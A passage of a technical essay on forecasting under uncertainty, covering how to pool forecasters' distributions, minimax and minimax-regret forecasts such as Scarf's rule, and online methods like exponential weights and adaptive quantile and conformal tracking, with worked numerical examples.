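Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision stops changing as rarer events are included. A planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings, for example, can first consider earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. The LINEX forecast fails this check. Other scientists can at least test a cutoff based on ice cores, because it is a claim about the climate, but a cutoff chosen to make a sum finite is as arbitrary as the round-number horizon under squared loss.

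It is often better to change the loss function. Once a flood has destroyed the whole town, further metres of water add little to the damage, so the exponential curve has to flatten somewhere. Weitzman argues that for climate change the ceiling is something like the value of civilisation, which is high enough for the tail to dominate the calculation anyway. His argument deserves serious consideration for global catastrophes, but most forecasts have much less at stake.

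### Pooling several forecasters

The candidate distributions may also come from different people. Suppose two forecasters give normal distributions for a date, one with a mean of 2030 and the other with a mean of 2050, both with a standard deviation of 5 years.

Averaging probabilities means averaging, for each date, the two forecasters' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. This is the Bayesian method with the two forecasters as equally weighted candidates. Averaging quantiles means averaging, for each probability, the two dates by which the forecasters give the event that probability of having happened. Both methods give a mean of 2040, but the standard deviation is 11.2 years when averaging probabilities and 5 years when averaging quantiles. The 10% quantile is late 2025 by the first method and 2033 by the second.

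The quantile average gives an 80% chance that the event will happen between about 2033.6 and 2046.4, although each forecaster considers that unlikely and puts the chance at 24%.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) gives the general reason. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities produces a distribution whose variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens it. If we average their quantiles instead, the variance is at most the average of their variances, however far apart the forecasters are.

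Cooke tested quantile averaging and probability averaging on 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. If a pooled forecast is well calibrated, about 5% of the known answers should fall below its 5% quantile, and likewise for its other quantiles. A test at the 5% significance level rejected calibration for the quantile average in 28 studies and for the probability average in only 2.

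Lichtendahl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Using professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, they found that the quantile average did better, both when the probability average was overconfident and when it was underconfident. The results may differ because the groups of forecasters differed. Only 26% of Cooke's experts passed the calibration test individually, so their pooled forecasts needed to be wider. Economists forecasting the same few statistics from the same published data probably disagree less, so a pool that ignores their disagreement does less harm. Cooke's studies are the closer comparison for a date on which forecasters differ by decades.

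Even averaging probabilities can be wrong if the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence about the same quantity. Nordhaus imagined splitting 10,010 measurements into a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. Averaging the 95% limits from the two groups gives a far wider range than analysing all the measurements together. He accused Weitzman of making this mistake when he pooled 22 studies of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, not as repeated samples from one. Averaging the probabilities is right if the studies are rival models, but if they are separate samples, the pooled distribution should be narrower than most of the individual ones.

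Timelines are also hard to average because a few people give enormous numbers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). This rules out averaging the years, and therefore averaging the quantiles.

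Adamczewski pools by medians instead. The median of the researchers' probabilities for each date gives the same curve as the median of their dates for each probability, so the direction doesn't matter. But the pool can leave out a minority's view entirely. If two forecasters share the distribution centred on 2030 and a third has the one centred on 2050, the median pool is exactly the distribution centred on 2030.

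*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) shows that the median pool is better calibrated than the probability average if the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers and have no record of forecasting AGI, so neither condition is safe to assume. Adamczewski himself has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

In his plots for six milestones, the median pool starts below the probability average and later rises above it, so the median gives later dates for the low quantiles and earlier dates for the high ones. For full automation of occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which raise the average but have little effect on the median. Someone for whom forecasting too late is much worse than forecasting too early needs a low quantile, and so could be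 harmed most by leaving out the people who expect the event soon.

Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to probabilities near zero. Pooling 1% with 10% this way gives 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for a plain average, and pooling 0.1% with 10% gives 1.0%, compared with 5.05%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because so many respondents' curves reached 0% or 100%. A single 0% forces the pool to zero, unless someone else is at 100%, in which case the pool is undefined. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average when one expert puts the chance at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and the reader can't tell which to trust. If one of the two is right and each is equally likely to be, the chance is 5.5%, the same as the plain average.

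All of these pools treat the forecasters equally. Cooke also tried weighting experts by their accuracy and precision on the questions with known answers. This gave the best combined score in 40 of the 49 studies, although the weights were set and tested on the same questions. Anyone pooling forecasts of a first-ever event could set weights using related questions that resolve sooner, but would have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to the event.

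## Choosing a forecast for the worst case in a set of distributions

Pooling distributions requires weights, and choosing equal weights is also a judgment. A forecaster who can't defend any weights can keep the candidate distributions separate and work out how badly each forecast could do across them. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions the forecaster can't rule out. It may contain two experts' distributions, every distribution with a certain mean, or every distribution that fits an incomplete record.

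The minimax forecast is the one whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. It solves

minimise over x: max over P in the set of E_P[L(x, Y)]

where E_P is the expectation if P is the true distribution. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in the 1940s. Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, suggested minimising the worst regret instead, as Dominitz and Manski (2024) recount in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*. Regret here means the expected loss of a forecast beyond that of the best forecast for the true distribution:

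regret of x under P = E_P[L(x, Y)] − min over z of E_P[L(z, Y)]

The minimax-regret forecast minimises the largest regret over the set. Operations researchers use the term "distributionally robust optimisation" for optimising against a set of distributions in general.

### Two candidates, two answers

Suppose a firm is forecasting the year a new drug will reach the market. If the regulator uses procedure A, the date has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years. Under procedure B, it has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The firm doesn't know which procedure the regulator will use. Its loss is squared error, so its expected loss under each procedure is the variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean.

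| Forecast | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 2035 | 29 | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| 2039.8 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 104 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The minimax forecast is 2039.8. Every forecast has an expected loss of at least 100 under B, so the expected loss under A can rise to 100 before it affects the worst case. Regret subtracts the expected loss of the best forecast for each distribution, and the minimax-regret forecast is 2035, halfway between the means.

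### Knowing only the range

Now suppose the forecaster is sure only that the outcome lies between L and U, and faces pinball loss. The worst distribution for a forecast x puts all of its probability at one end. If the outcome is L, the loss is a × (x − L), and if it is U, the loss is b × (U − x). Moving x reduces one of these and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

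x = (aL + bU)/(a + b)

With L = 2028, U = 2048, a = 9 and b = 1, the forecast is 2030. The worst loss is 18, which occurs if the forecast is two years too late, at 9 a year, or 18 years too early, at 1 a year.

The minimax-regret forecast is the same as the minimax-loss forecast in this case. Regret under a mixture of distributions is never more than the largest regret among them, so the worst cases are again distributions in which one outcome is certain. The best forecast then has no loss, so regret equals loss.

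The forecast is much more sensitive to L than to U. Moving L one year earlier makes the forecast 0.9 years earlier, while moving U one year later makes it only 0.1 years later.

Even a little data can greatly reduce the largest regret if it comes from the same distribution as the outcome. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) derives the minimax-regret rule for a known range and n past observations. Under this rule, the forecaster sorts the observations and picks one of two neighbouring values at random, with a fixed probability. With a = b = 1 and a single observation, the forecast is that observation. This reduces the largest regret from one half of the range to one eighth, or from 10 years to 2.5 on a 20-year range.

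Sometimes the record covers only part of the range. A bakery that sells out doesn't find out how many more loaves it could have sold. Suppose it has always stocked 100 loaves, has sold out on 20% of days, and knows that demand never exceeds 200. A missed sale costs 9 and an unsold loaf costs 1, so the best order is the 90% quantile, which is somewhere above 100. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) finds that the worst case for regret puts weight on either the highest past stock level or the maximum demand. (The newsvendor problem is the standard name for choosing how much of a perishable product to stock.)

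If the hidden demand is all at 100, each loaf ordered beyond 100 wastes 1. If it is all at 200, each loaf short of 200 loses 9 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 on average. The two regrets are equal at an order of 150 loaves. If demand could reach 300, they would be equal at 200.

If the bakery had sold out on only 5% of days, the 90% quantile would lie within its records. It would be the same for every distribution in the set, so the same order would be best for all of them and the largest regret would be zero. A forecaster can therefore know very little about a distribution without this affecting the forecast. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) considers a harder case, in which managers chose stock levels using clues about demand that the records omit. The set is then larger, because the records don't determine how often each level of demand occurs, even within the range they cover.

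### Scarf's rule

In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out what a shop should order if it knows the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of demand but nothing about the shape of the distribution. Pinball loss can be written as

½(a + b) × |Y − x| + ½(b − a) × (Y − x)

The expectation of the second term depends only on the mean. For the first, the average of |Y − x| is at most the square root of the average of (Y − x)², which is √(σ² + (x − μ)²). The expected loss is therefore at most

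½(a + b) × √(σ² + (x − μ)²) + ½(a − b) × (x − μ)

Some distribution reaches this bound for every x, namely one with two possible outcomes at equal distances on either side of x. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives an equivalent bound. Setting its derivative to zero produces Scarf's rule:

x = μ + (σ/2) × (√(b/a) − √(a/b))

The worst expected loss is then σ√(ab).

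For a date with a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 3 years, a = 9 and b = 1 give 2036. The worst distribution has a 10% chance of 2031 and a 90% chance of 2041. A forecaster who assumed a normal distribution would use its 10% quantile, 2036.2, so the shape hardly matters at this level. It matters much more when the costs are very unequal. The table shows how far each forecast lies above the mean, in standard deviations:

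| b/a | Quantile level | Scarf's rule | Normal quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 99 | 99% | 4.92 | 2.33 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 15.79 | 3.09 |

At moderate cost ratios, Scarf's rule stays closer to the mean than the normal quantile does, so preparing for the worst case doesn't always mean a larger safety margin. At extreme ratios, the margin grows with the square root of b/a. At every level, the margin equals the quantile of a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled by σ/√2. Someone who knows the variance exactly and uses Scarf's rule therefore chooses the same margins as someone who assumes this scaled t distribution, which has infinite variance.

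*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) also compares Scarf's rule with the best orders for an exponential distribution, using a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500 for both. At the 90% level, Scarf's rule gives 117 units and the exponential quantile is 115. At the 99% level, the rule gives 296 units and the quantile is 230.

### A mean known only to lie in an interval

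Under squared loss, the regret of forecasting x is (x − m)², where m is the mean, because the variance cancels. If m could be anywhere between m₁ and m₂, the largest regret is the squared distance from x to the farther end. The midpoint, (m₁ + m₂)/2, minimizes this largest regret, making it (m₂ − m₁)²/4.

*More Data or Better Data?* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) applies this to surveys with missing answers. Suppose a health agency wants to forecast the share of people who will accept a vaccine. Only 60% respond, and 70% of those say yes. The share is 42% if none of the nonrespondents would accept it and 82% if all of them would. Forecasting the midpoint, 62%, has a largest regret of 0.04, while forecasting 70%, the average among respondents, has a largest regret of 0.078. The 70% forecast would be good if nonrespondents resembled respondents, but the survey provides no evidence on whether they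 do.

Sampling error adds to the problem. If a known fraction r of people respond and the agency has K responses, the largest regret of the midpoint forecast is

¼ × (r²/K + (1 − r)²)

More responses reduce only the first term. Suppose an answer costs 1 in a survey with an 80% response rate and 4 in a survey that reaches everyone. A budget of 84 buys 84 answers from the first survey or 21 from the second, and the largest regret is the same for both. With a larger budget, the smaller but complete survey is better.

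Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calculated the largest regret for yes-or-no outcomes when an agency samples 100 people and half respond. It was 0.062 for the midpoint and 0.240 for the average among respondents. Limiting the difference between respondents and non-respondents to 50 percentage points did not change the result for the midpoint, because the limit did not exclude the worst cases.

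The minimax forecast uses the survey much less. Forecasting 50% for a yes-or-no outcome has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever happens. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the true share is 50%, which is within the survey's interval. The minimax forecast is therefore 50%, and it would still be 50% if the interval ran from 48% to 98%.

### The distribution behind a minimax forecast

A minimax forecaster often behaves like a Bayesian with one particular distribution. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, identify that distribution using a generalised entropy, the expected loss that remains after making the best forecast:

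H(P) = min over x of E_P[L(x, Y)]

For squared loss, H is the variance. For logarithmic loss, the forecaster reports a whole distribution, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that distribution gave to the outcome. H is then the Shannon entropy.

Their argument treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the distribution. A saddle point is a pair, x* and P*, such that x* is the best forecast for P* and P* is the worst distribution in the set for x*. Neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. For any other distribution P in the set,

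H(P) ≤ E_P[L(x*, Y)] ≤ E_P*[L(x*, Y)] = H(P*)

so P* has the highest entropy in the set. Any other forecast has an expected loss of at least H(P*) under P*, so x* is minimax. Grünwald and Dawid prove that a saddle point exists under fairly broad conditions, most of which require the set to include all mixtures of its members.

In the drug example, adding the mixtures of A and B to the set changes neither the minimax forecast nor the minimax-regret forecast. The mixture with the highest variance gives 98% of the weight to B. Its mean, 2039.8, is the minimax forecast, and its variance, 100.04, is slightly above B's. The minimax-regret forecast, 2035, is what a Bayesian who gave A and B equal weights would choose. In both cases the weights come from the loss and the spread of the two distributions, not from evidence about which procedure the regulator will use.

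Maximizing the entropy doesn't always determine the forecast. In the range example, the maximum-entropy distribution gives 10% to 2028 and 90% to 2048. Every date between those two has the same expected loss under this distribution, 18, but only 2030 is minimax. Grünwald and Dawid give a similar example with a coin of unknown bias.

The theorem also clarifies the older maximum entropy principle, which recommends the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit what is known. That choice is minimax for logarithmic loss, but other losses require other entropies. If only the mean and variance are known, maximizing Shannon entropy gives the normal distribution, whose 99% quantile is less than half as far from the mean as Scarf's forecast. The paper takes no position on whether anyone should use minimax rules, and it warns that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

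### Building a set around the data

Scarf's set fixes two moments, the mean and the variance. A forecaster can also fix other averages, or start from a distribution based on past data and include every distribution close enough to it. The starting distribution is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each past observation the same probability. The forecaster then has to choose a measure of distance and a radius.

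One natural measure is the extra expected loss from using the best forecast for Q when P is true. Grünwald and Dawid call this a discrepancy, which is the same as regret. For squared loss, it is the squared difference between the means of P and Q. For logarithmic loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If P is within a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence of the empirical distribution, P gives no probability to anything that isn't in the data. The worst distribution in a set of such distributions can make past disasters more frequent, but it can't include a larger one, so the set is unsuitable for guarding against an event that has never happened.

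Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A set defined by this distance can include distributions with outcomes that are absent from the past data. But with pinball loss, when outcomes can be any real number, a radius of r raises the worst expected loss of every forecast by the same amount, r times the larger of a and b. A larger radius therefore gives a more cautious estimate of the loss, but the minimax forecast remains the quantile of the past data.

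Using these sets also means treating the data as a guide to the distribution that will generate the outcome. Dominitz and Manski instead define each possibility as a pair of distributions, one for the data and one for the outcome. A set of such pairs can include cases where the future differs from the past, and robust methods for drifting data start from this possibility.

### Is it reasonable to prepare for the worst?

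De Finetti and Savage argued that a coherent person acts on a single distribution. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a counterexample by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single distribution for the second urn explains this, because it would have to give both red and black a probability below 50%.

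A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose a person thinks anywhere between 30 and 70 of the balls in the second urn are black, and values a bet by its lowest expected payoff. A bet that pays $100 on either colour is then worth $30 in the second urn and $50 in the first. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour makes the bet on the second urn worth $50 as well, because the chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains.

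Gilboa and Schmeidler change the usual axioms mainly in how they treat this kind of hedging. Under the standard independence axiom, a preference between two options survives mixing each of them with the same third option. They require this only when the third option has the same value in every state of the world. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. These two axioms and more familiar ones, such as consistent ranking, all hold exactly when the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. With losses instead of utilities, this is the minimax rule.

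Someone who accepts the full independence axiom will see the uncertainty aversion as a mistake. But a person who follows the weaker axioms can avoid de Finetti's guaranteed loss by refusing to bet on either colour at $50.

The theorem derives the set of distributions from the person's choices and doesn't specify which ones should belong to it, so the set could be much smaller than the range that the evidence allows. This partly answers Savage's complaint that minimax is "ultrapessimistic". Another partial answer is Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 proposal to minimise a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, although someone then has to choose the weight.

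The complaint is strongest when the minimax choice doesn't depend on the evidence, as in the vaccine survey. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds the same problem in medicine when trial data only partly determine how well a new treatment works. A rule that maximises worst-case expected welfare then keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. Ruling out dominated rules doesn't help, because no decision rule is dominated in the problems the paper studies.

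Scarf's rule for inventory orders still applies if a shop knows only an interval for mean demand and an upper limit on the variance, according to *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023). If the shop maximises its worst expected profit, the worst case has the lowest mean in the interval, so the shop orders as if demand were weak. Much of the lost profit in that case comes from low demand, which no order could have changed, so regret excludes it.

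This is close to Manski's main argument for regret. The largest regret measures how much worse a decision can be because the decision-maker doesn't know the true distribution. If it is small, the decision is nearly the best under every distribution in the set. In a balanced clinical trial of two treatments, minimising the largest regret leads, at least approximately, to the choice most people would make anyway, which is the treatment with the better average result.

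Minimizing maximum regret can also mean ignoring the data. Manski describes a result by Jörg Stoye for patients who differ in a continuous trait, such as weight. If the set of distributions does not limit how a treatment's effect varies with the trait, the minimax-regret rule makes no use of the trial results. Using them requires assuming that patients with similar weights respond similarly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't support minimax regret. One reason, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that removing options the rule wouldn't have chosen can change its choice. Suppose the drug company's planning office rejects any date before 2034. The minimax-regret forecast was 2035, which is still allowed. But the lowest available expected loss under A rises from 4 to 20, so the regret of every remaining forecast under A falls by 16. The new minimax-regret forecast is 2035.8, almost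 ten months later, while the minimax forecast is still 2039.8.

Manski replies that a choice should be judged by whether it leads to worse results, and a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. This is a fair defence of either date on its own. It is less helpful to two offices with the same evidence but different lists of permitted dates, since they will report different forecasts. They can avoid this by measuring regret against all dates, including those they don't permit.

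A more practical worry is that the forecast depends largely on the set, which the forecaster chooses. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) considers a shop that knows the mean of demand, its mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) and its maximum. Suppose the mean is 100, the mean absolute deviation is 20 and the best order is the 80% quantile. A pessimistic shop that orders the smallest amount consistent with these facts will order more than 100 only if the maximum is 150 or less.

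Bayesians also have to make disputable choices, and specifying a set requires fewer of them than specifying a full distribution. Some sets have a solid basis, such as the interval in the vaccine survey, which follows from the response rate. Modest assumptions can also shrink a set usefully. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, calculated the largest regret from choosing treatments with prediction models that were wrong in known ways. This regret was large when the set allowed any relation between a patient's trait and the risk of illness, but it was often close to zero when risk could only rise with the trait and the planner chose a suitable threshold for treatment.

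Scarf's set is harder to justify for a one-off event. A bakery can estimate the mean and variance of demand from a long record, though that record also contains a good deal of information about the distribution's shape. Someone forecasting an unprecedented event has no record from which to estimate the mean, variance or shape.

### When the set allows "never"

Suppose the set includes a distribution with a one-in-a-million chance that the event never happens. Every date then has an infinite expected loss under pinball loss, as with the law that might never pass. All dates therefore have the same worst case, so the minimax rule gives no way to choose between them. Forecasting "never" also has an infinite expected loss if the event might happen, because the forecast would then be infinitely late.

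Capping the loss at a horizon H, so that "never" counts as H, makes the worst case finite. If the forecaster can rule out only dates before L, the range formula applies with H in place of U. With L = 2028, it gives:

| Horizon | a = 9, b = 1 | a = b | a = 1, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 2030 | 2038 | 2046 |
| 2078 | 2033 | 2053 | 2073 |
| 2128 | 2038 | 2078 | 2118 |

Every pinball forecast here depends only on the earliest date, the horizon, and the penalties for lateness and earliness. With a single distribution, the horizon need not affect the forecast. If lateness and earliness are penalized equally, each extra year of horizon adds half a year to the forecast. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* similarly warns that sets of distributions with no limit on the possible outcomes often produce degenerate results.

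Using regret can sometimes remove the need for a horizon, because the difference between the losses of two forecasts is finite even if the event never happens. Suppose that several forecasters disagree about whether an event will ever happen, but all put the 10% quantile between 2029 and 2035. With a = 9 and b = 1, that quantile is the best forecast under each distribution. A forecast x has a regret of at most 9 × (x − 2029) if it is later than the best forecast, and at most 2035 − x if it is earlier. The larger of these bounds is smallest at 2029.6, where they are equal.

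This only works if every distribution in the set eventually reaches the required level. Adding one forecaster who gives the event a 5% chance of ever happening would make the regret of every date infinite again. Even a 40% chance would have the same effect if early and late errors were penalized equally.

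## Forecasting with no distribution at all

The minimax rule doesn't help choose a date when the ambiguity set gives every date the same worst-case loss. A forecaster who makes the same kind of forecast repeatedly can instead try to lose little more than rival forecasters do on the same outcomes, however large the losses are. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that expected loss is undefined without a probability model, so in their basic setting they add up the actual losses over many rounds.

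When no distribution is assumed, the outcomes can be any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method. Regret here means the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the rival that was best in hindsight, out of N rivals. A rival can be a person, a statistical model or a constant forecast. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues gave an early analysis of this kind in *How to Use Expert Advice*, which dealt with yes-or-no outcomes and made no assumptions about how they arose.

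### Exponential weights

The standard method keeps one weight per rival:

1. Give each of the N rivals a weight of 1/N.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the rivals' forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each rival's weight by e^(−η × its loss).
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights react. If η = 0.43, then before rescaling, a rival with a loss of 1 keeps 65% of its weight and a rival with no loss keeps all of it.

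This resembles the Bayesian method of reweighting candidate distributions, and *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the new weights as a posterior distribution. If a rival's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, and η = 1, step 3 is exactly Bayes' rule. The guarantee for exponential weights holds even if every rival is wrong, whereas the Bayesian interpretation assumes that one of the candidates is true.

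For convex losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

where T is the number of rounds. (A loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses. Squared, absolute and pinball loss all qualify.) The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound that *MetaCURL* (2024) quotes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi:

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

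The proof follows the total weight when nobody rescales it. The total starts at 1. After T rounds it is at least the weight of the best rival alone, which is

(1/N) × e^(−η × best rival's total loss)

It also can't be too large. In each round, the total shrinks by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). Hoeffding's lemma says that, for losses between 0 and 1, this average is at most e^(−η × average loss + η²/8). Convexity makes the forecaster's own loss no larger than the average loss, so after T rounds the total weight is at most

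e^(−η × forecaster's total loss + η²T/8)

The first expression can't exceed the second, and taking logarithms gives the bound. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses the same steps for rivals that make forecasts only in some rounds. The argument uses the word "probability" only as a name for weights that add up to 1.

Dividing by T gives the largest possible excess loss per round:

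| Rivals | T = 1 | T = 100 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 0.26 | 0.026 |

With ten rivals and 100 rounds, the forecaster loses at most about 0.11 more per round than the best rival. If there is only one round, the bound is above 1, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

The number of rivals affects the bound much less than the number of rounds does. Going from ten rivals to a thousand raises the bound by only 73%, so even unlikely rivals are worth including. The main weakness of the guarantee is that it is relative, so a forecaster who nearly matches the best of ten bad rivals is also bad. Including more rivals gives some protection against this.

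The bound can also be weak in practice. At the vaccine clinic, each patient turned away adds 4 to the loss, so if demand and all the rivals' orders lie between 10 and 80, the loss in one day can reach 280. After 100 days with ten rivals, the bound on the excess is 30 a day, about as much as the expected loss of the best order, 29. It falls to 3 a day only after 10,000 days, or 27 years. The actual excess is usually smaller, since the bound covers even the worst possible sequence of demand.

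The best η depends on T, which the forecaster may not know. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that setting η to √(4 ln N / t) in round t keeps the regret below √(T ln N) at every T. Not knowing T therefore raises the regret bound by at most 41%, from 0.11 to 0.15 per round in the example.

Squared loss allows a much better guarantee. For probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives a method whose average regret against N rivals over T rounds is at most (ln N)/(2T). With ten rivals, this bound is 0.012 for 100 rounds. For a single round it is 1.15, which still guarantees nothing because the squared loss can't exceed 1.

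### When the best rival changes

A forecasting method that was best for years can become useless after a structural break, and exponential weighting is slow to shift weight away from it. Suppose two methods start with equal weights, and one has a loss 0.5 lower than the other's in each of 60 rounds, then 0.5 higher in every round after a break. Their weights become equal again only 60 rounds after the break.

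In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) solved this with a method now called fixed share. After each update, the method takes a small fraction of every rival's weight and divides it equally among the others, so no rival's weight can shrink to almost nothing. With a fraction of 1%, the rival that is better after the break regains half of the weight in 12 rounds instead of 60. But before the break, about 5% of the weight stays on the worse rival.

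A more demanding version of regret compares the forecaster with the best sequence of rivals that has at most k changes. With ten rivals, 100 rounds and three changes, there are about 1.1 billion such sequences. Treating each sequence as a separate rival would raise ln N from 2.3 to 20.9 and the bound on regret per round from 0.11 to 0.32. Fixed share comes within 4% of that bound while keeping only ten weights. With 1,000 rounds and three changes, the bound is 0.12, so a forecaster needs about ten times as many rounds to get nearly the same guarantee as without changes.

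If the best rival changes in almost every round, the sequence is too hard to match, and the bound becomes useless. The method needs no assumption about when the breaks come, but its guarantee is good only if they are rare.

More recent methods build the competing models from past data. Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching Under Distribution Drift*, fit the same kind of model to stretches of data that begin at different dates, then choose among the fits by their recent losses. They bound the method's loss relative to the best available model in each round, and the bound grows with the total drift.

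### Tracking a quantile

Someone with pinball loss can do without rivals altogether and aim directly for the quantile at level τ = b/(a + b). Online quantile tracking starts from any number q(1) and corrects it after each outcome y(t):

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(τ − 1[y(t) ≤ q(t)])

The bracketed term is 1 if the outcome was at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. The forecast therefore rises by ητ when the outcome is above it and falls by η(1 − τ) when it is not. Each update moves the forecast slightly in the direction that would have lowered that round's pinball loss.

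With the clinic's τ = 0.8 and η = 5 doses, the manager thaws 4 more doses after a day with a shortage and 1 fewer after a day without one. The order can settle around a level only if there are about four days without a shortage for each day with one, which is what an 80% quantile means.

Updating the tracker requires knowing whether the outcome exceeded the forecast, but not by how much. It therefore suits the bakery, which can't observe its full demand on days when it sells out. Exponential weights would require the loss of each competing forecast, which the bakery can't calculate on those days.

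Long-run coverage, the share of outcomes at or below their forecasts, approaches τ for any bounded sequence. To see why, add up the corrections over T rounds. All the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving

q(T+1) − q(1) = ηT × (τ − coverage)

Coverage can therefore be far from τ only if the forecast has moved a long way. If every outcome lies between L and U, it can't. A forecast above U is sure to cover the next outcome and so comes down, and a forecast below L is sure to miss and goes up. The forecast never leaves the range by more than one step, and

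|coverage − τ| ≤ (U − L + η)/(ηT)

With demand between 10 and 80 doses and η = 5, the bound is 15/T, which is 15 percentage points after 100 days and 1.5 after 1,000. Raising η to 20 lowers the bound to 4.5/T, but also makes the order jump by 16 doses after every shortage.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) made this argument for prediction intervals in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They adapted conformal prediction, which sets the width of a 90% interval so that about 90% of comparable past errors would have fallen inside it. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable. Adaptive conformal inference drops that assumption and adjusts the percentage used to set the width, raising it after each miss to widen the interval and lowering it slightly after each success to narrow it.

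Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on share prices. They used a volatility rule of the same form as the one behind Gneiting's simulated asset, but had to estimate its coefficients from the latest 1,250 trading days. Intervals with a fixed 90% level failed badly for some shares, including Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals did well for all 12 shares tested. For the four shares plotted, two-year coverage stayed within the range expected from chance.

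These results are much better than the guarantee. With the step size used here, the bound on the coverage error is 181/T, which takes about seven years of trading to fall to ten percentage points. Because the bound is so loose over two years, the adaptive intervals' good record over such periods is evidence about share prices and the volatility model, and might not carry over to a more adversarial sequence.

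The guarantee also allows the misses to come all at once. Fang and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Spatio-Temporal Decoupling for Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, report that such adaptive methods cover too few outcomes during abrupt shifts in volatility, when users most need them. A larger step shortens the lag but makes the forecasts less stable. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore combines several competing trackers with different settings, so users don't have to choose one speed in advance.

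Predicting the errors can reduce the lag. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) tried this on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed the outcome eight times, and the corrected intervals missed it three times. Most of the improvement came from a second model trained on the ensemble's errors in other states, where the wave arrived at around the same time. The coverage guarantee would hold even if the second model could not predict the errors at all.

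### Right coverage with poor forecasts

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that it is easy to get coverage right by cheating. The clinic's manager could thaw 80 doses on four days out of five and none on the fifth. If between 1 and 80 patients come each day, coverage is exactly 80%. With the demand probabilities from the original example, the average cost is 64 a day, compared with 29 for thawing 40 doses every day.

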